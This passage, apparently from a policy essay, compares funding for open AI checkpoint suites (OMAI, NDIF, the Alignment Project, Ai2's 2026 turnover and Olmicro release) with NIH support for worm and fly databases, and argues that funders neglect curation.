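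The UK government's AI Security Institute started the £15 million Alignment Project with a group of partners in July 2025. The project offered researchers grants and cloud computing. Its subjects included interpretability and learning theory, so a study of how a behaviour forms during training could qualify. Earlier that year, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects on the science of AI safety.

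These calls allow researchers to use a checkpoint suite but give them no particular reason to. That may be the right choice, since the best model depends on the research question. But a group applying for money to study sycophancy doesn't have to agree on tests with another group or add its altered checkpoints to a shared collection. The funders' published project lists don't show which model each project used or whether later projects built on earlier ones.

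The start-up Stability AI donated the computing power that EleutherAI used to build Pythia, the best-known checkpoint suite. When EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023, its supporters included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Relying on a company to donate GPUs is risky for anything that researchers expect to use for decades.

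The table sets these programmes beside two newer awards, one for data services and one for a climate model.

| Programme | Sum | Date | What the money buys | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMAI, NSF's share | $75M, of which $18.1M obligated by November 2025 | August 2025 to July 2030 | Open models, documentation, interfaces, training | Building models |
| OMAI, Nvidia's share | $77M in technology, resources and expertise | From August 2025 | Support for the same project | Compute |
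| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9M, of which $6.2M obligated by August 2025 | May 2024 to April 2028 | Shared hosting, a software library, courses | Access tools |
| NAIRR pilot | Mostly contributions in kind | From January 2024 | Computing time, data and models | Compute |
| Open Philanthropy's call | About $40M | February 2025 | Technical safety research | Research |
| Alignment Project | £15M at launch | July 2025 | Alignment research and cloud computing | Research, compute |
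| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | February 2025 | 27 safety projects | Research |
| NSF data systems and services | $83M | July 2026 | Data services for AI and science | Upkeep, in part |
| Google's award to Ai2 | About $5M, plus $1.8M in cloud credits | November 2026 | An open climate model | Building an applied model |

### Ai2 in 2026

Ai2, which received the largest award in the table, announced on March 12, 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after two and a half years. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over temporarily. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf called the cost of open research at that scale "extraordinary", and said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. He said Ai2 would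 continue Olmo and that all its programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and three other senior people from Ai2 for its Superintelligence team. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had helped lead both Olmo and OMAI. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* linked the departures to changes at Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology. The $3.1 billion fund, created under Allen's instructions, was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with a process in which Ai2 submits proposals. People familiar with the matter expected the fund to favor practical uses of AI over open foundation models.

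By May at least ten former Ai2 staff were at Microsoft, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld and other members of what GeekWire called the core of the Olmo effort. Ai2 described this as "a small number of departures" and pointed to its new cluster. Noah Smith, the head of OMAI, had stayed, and Iz Beltagy, an original Olmo team member, had returned as a research lead. Clark outlined a plan to combine open models with applied work in science, robotics and the environment.

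It was still reasonable to doubt Olmo's future, because the people who best knew how to build it had left and its largest regular funder seemed to be turning to other work. But the reports about the foundation's preferences came from unnamed people, and its spokesperson said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the foundation was still developing its strategy. GeekWire reported that the foundation's first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, then announced her departure less than a year after its launch. This made the foundation's plans harder to predict.

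The next sizeable award was for applied work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reported on November 4 that Google would pay Ai2 to turn NeuralGCM, an AI weather model, into a tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. Ai2 will add an ocean to the model and release the training code. The award is consistent with a move towards applications, but it isn't direct evidence about the Allen foundation because Google made the decision.

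On November 30 Ai2 released Olmicro, the first of four fully open releases planned for that week. Ai2 says researchers had asked for small open models they could study on modest hardware. In its *Beyond the Model* announcement, Ai2 also argues that outsiders had used its earlier records to find faults that would have stayed hidden in a closed system. The release includes checkpoints, logs and shorter experiments on the design, so Ai2 has begun to publish some of the exploratory work it described in its cluster announcement.

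Olmicro is good evidence that Ai2 could still finish a checkpoint suite after losing many of its senior people. It is weaker evidence that Ai2 could build a successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, because Olmicro's largest model is less than a tenth of that size and its architecture builds on Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 had already released in March.

Small suites also avoid most of the expense that worried Hilf. At the $5 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, pretraining all five Olmicro models would cost roughly $150,000, if computing time rises in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens. If experiments took 82 per cent of the total computing time, the whole computing bill would be about $830,000, or about 0.5 per cent of $152 million. Salaries would add a good deal to that, but a non-profit that can't keep pace with Microsoft could evidently still afford to train a new small suite every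 few years.

Staff departures can make an existing suite harder to use as well as delay the next one. Two EleutherAI staff handled requests for Pythia's optimizer files. When people in such roles leave, the files may stay online, but there may be no one left to explain how they were made or which labels shouldn't be trusted. A grant for a new model doesn't necessarily pay anyone to document this.

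### Public money for flies and worms

American public agencies have paid for such upkeep in biology for decades. The NIH funds the worm stock centre, which has been at the University of Minnesota since 1992. It has also been the main funder of the databases for flies, worms, mice and other species. By comparison, OMAI's award lasts five years and NDIF's lasts four.

Years of funding have not made these resources secure. In 2021, Bellen, Hubbard and colleagues warned in *Model organism databases are in jeopardy* that NIH cuts would leave the databases with half their 2016 funding. The seven main databases had about 3.8 million users a year. Bellen and colleagues estimated that the NIH was spending $11 billion to $13 billion a year, about a quarter of its budget, on research with the seven species these databases cover.

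Part of the difficulty was that institutes and countries could benefit from the databases without paying for them. One NIH institute, the National Human Genome Research Institute, provided 90 per cent of the funding, but most of the research that relied on the databases fell under other institutes, such as those for cancer and ageing. More than half of each database's users were outside the United States, mainly in Europe, China and Japan, which contributed very little.

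Bellen and colleagues suggested several ways to spread the cost. One was for all the NIH institutes that support this research to contribute. Another was to charge each relevant grant up to $1,000 a year, which would raise at most about $21 million from the roughly 21,500 grants they counted. They were less keen on charging users directly, because this would add paperwork and exclude people with little money. FlyBase had already asked users for donations, but these covered only a small part of what it needed.

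The genome institute made the cuts both to save money and to develop a common platform, the Alliance of Genome Resources, which would let biologists search across species. Bellen and colleagues welcomed the platform but argued that it would depend on the curators whose funding was falling. Sharing software can save programmers' time, but curators still have to read the papers and decide what they found.

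The problem persisted four years later. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* (Babb, Bult and colleagues, 2025) reported on a workshop for people who run institute-funded resources. Biologists were producing more data, and more complicated data, while money for expert curation was flat or shrinking. The teams maintaining the shared vocabularies that link databases were also short of staff and had backlogs of requests. The workshop recommended using AI for some curation, with experts checking the results.

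In December 2025 six Nobel laureates co-authored *From nematode to Nobel*, which argues for funding the worm centre. According to the University of Minnesota's *An elegans solution* (2025), the centre's director, Ann Rougvie, organised the article after worm research won its fourth Nobel prize. She thought it wise to recruit the laureates even though the centre is heavily used.

All these warnings come from people who run the resources or depend on them. Their reports of falling budgets are reliable, but the harm they predict is harder to check. Bellen and colleagues did not measure how many experiments biologists abandoned or repeated because a database had fewer curators. Babb and colleagues implicitly recognised this gap when they asked for an independent group to assess the resources' return on investment. The best existing estimate of that return is probably Furman and Stern's calculation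 for the cells that moved to ATCC.

### Do AI funders neglect upkeep?

Findings about checkpoints may remain scattered partly because AI funders pay for models and computing power more readily than for curation. The programmes in the table give this hypothesis some support, since none of them has a stated purpose of checking published checkpoints for errors, collecting later findings about them or preserving the probes and altered models that users make. The New Hampshire award is the clearest case of funding for a community of users, but it is small and only partly for that purpose.

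NSF's latest data programme is the best example of a funder paying for large-scale infrastructure that is neither a model nor a cluster for training one. In July 2026 the agency announced $83 million for data systems and services, according to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation's future data backbone* (2026). One of the two main projects, a five-year effort called the Fabric for AI-Driven Science, will provide data services through a group of universities. But the project serves science in general, and moving and storing scientific data is a different job from judging whether a checkpoint has the right label.

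NDIF is another partial exception, because its budget covers a software library and a training programme as well as GPUs. OMAI's budget includes documentation. Both projects must do some upkeep to succeed, even if nobody calls it that in an announcement. Knowing how each budget is divided would be more informative than knowing the total, but public award records rarely show this.

Curation is much cheaper than hardware, so a funder could spend almost everything on models and compute and still pay for excellent curation. The worm centre's team is equivalent to about five full-time staff. At an assumed $150,000 a year for each full-time post, including overheads, a team of that size would cost about $750,000 a year, or $3.75 million over the five years of OMAI, which is about 2.5 per cent of the $152 million. The absence of any such team from the programmes' descriptions is therefore better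 evidence that curation has been neglected than hardware's large share of the money.

Biology also suggests that this preference is not unique to AI. The NIH spent billions of dollars on research with flies, worms and mice while it cut funding for the databases that researchers used. New discoveries and machines are easier to announce than work to keep an old file accurate, and the benefits of upkeep are spread over many people who don't pay for it. A good strain of worm from 1974 is still useful, but AI models date quickly, so a funder might reasonably hesitate to maintain Pythia for twenty years. Tests, probes and records of past mistakes might stay useful for longer than the models.

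Researchers may share the responsibility. Award records include only successful proposals, so they can't show whether funders rejected plans for a checkpoint resource centre or never received any. If funders rejected such plans, they would need to change their priorities, but if nobody applied, a small funding call specifically for curation could be enough.

The records also cannot show what a grant changed. Ai2 had built Olmo models before OMAI began, and might have built Olmo 3 without it. Strong groups win more grants, so a comparison of funded and unfunded groups would partly measure how good they were to begin with. If a programme were large enough, a funder could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed.

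A funder could cheaply run a better test of curation. It could pay a small team to check and document several suites, choosing at random which to finish in the first year and which in the second. Before starting, the team would agree with outside researchers on how to count papers that load an intermediate checkpoint or reuse another group's tests. If use rose for the first suites but not yet for the others, the funder would have evidence that a lack of curation had been an obstacle. With only a handful of suites, the test could detect a large effect but not a small one, so it might be better to randomise individual models and collections of probes within each suite.
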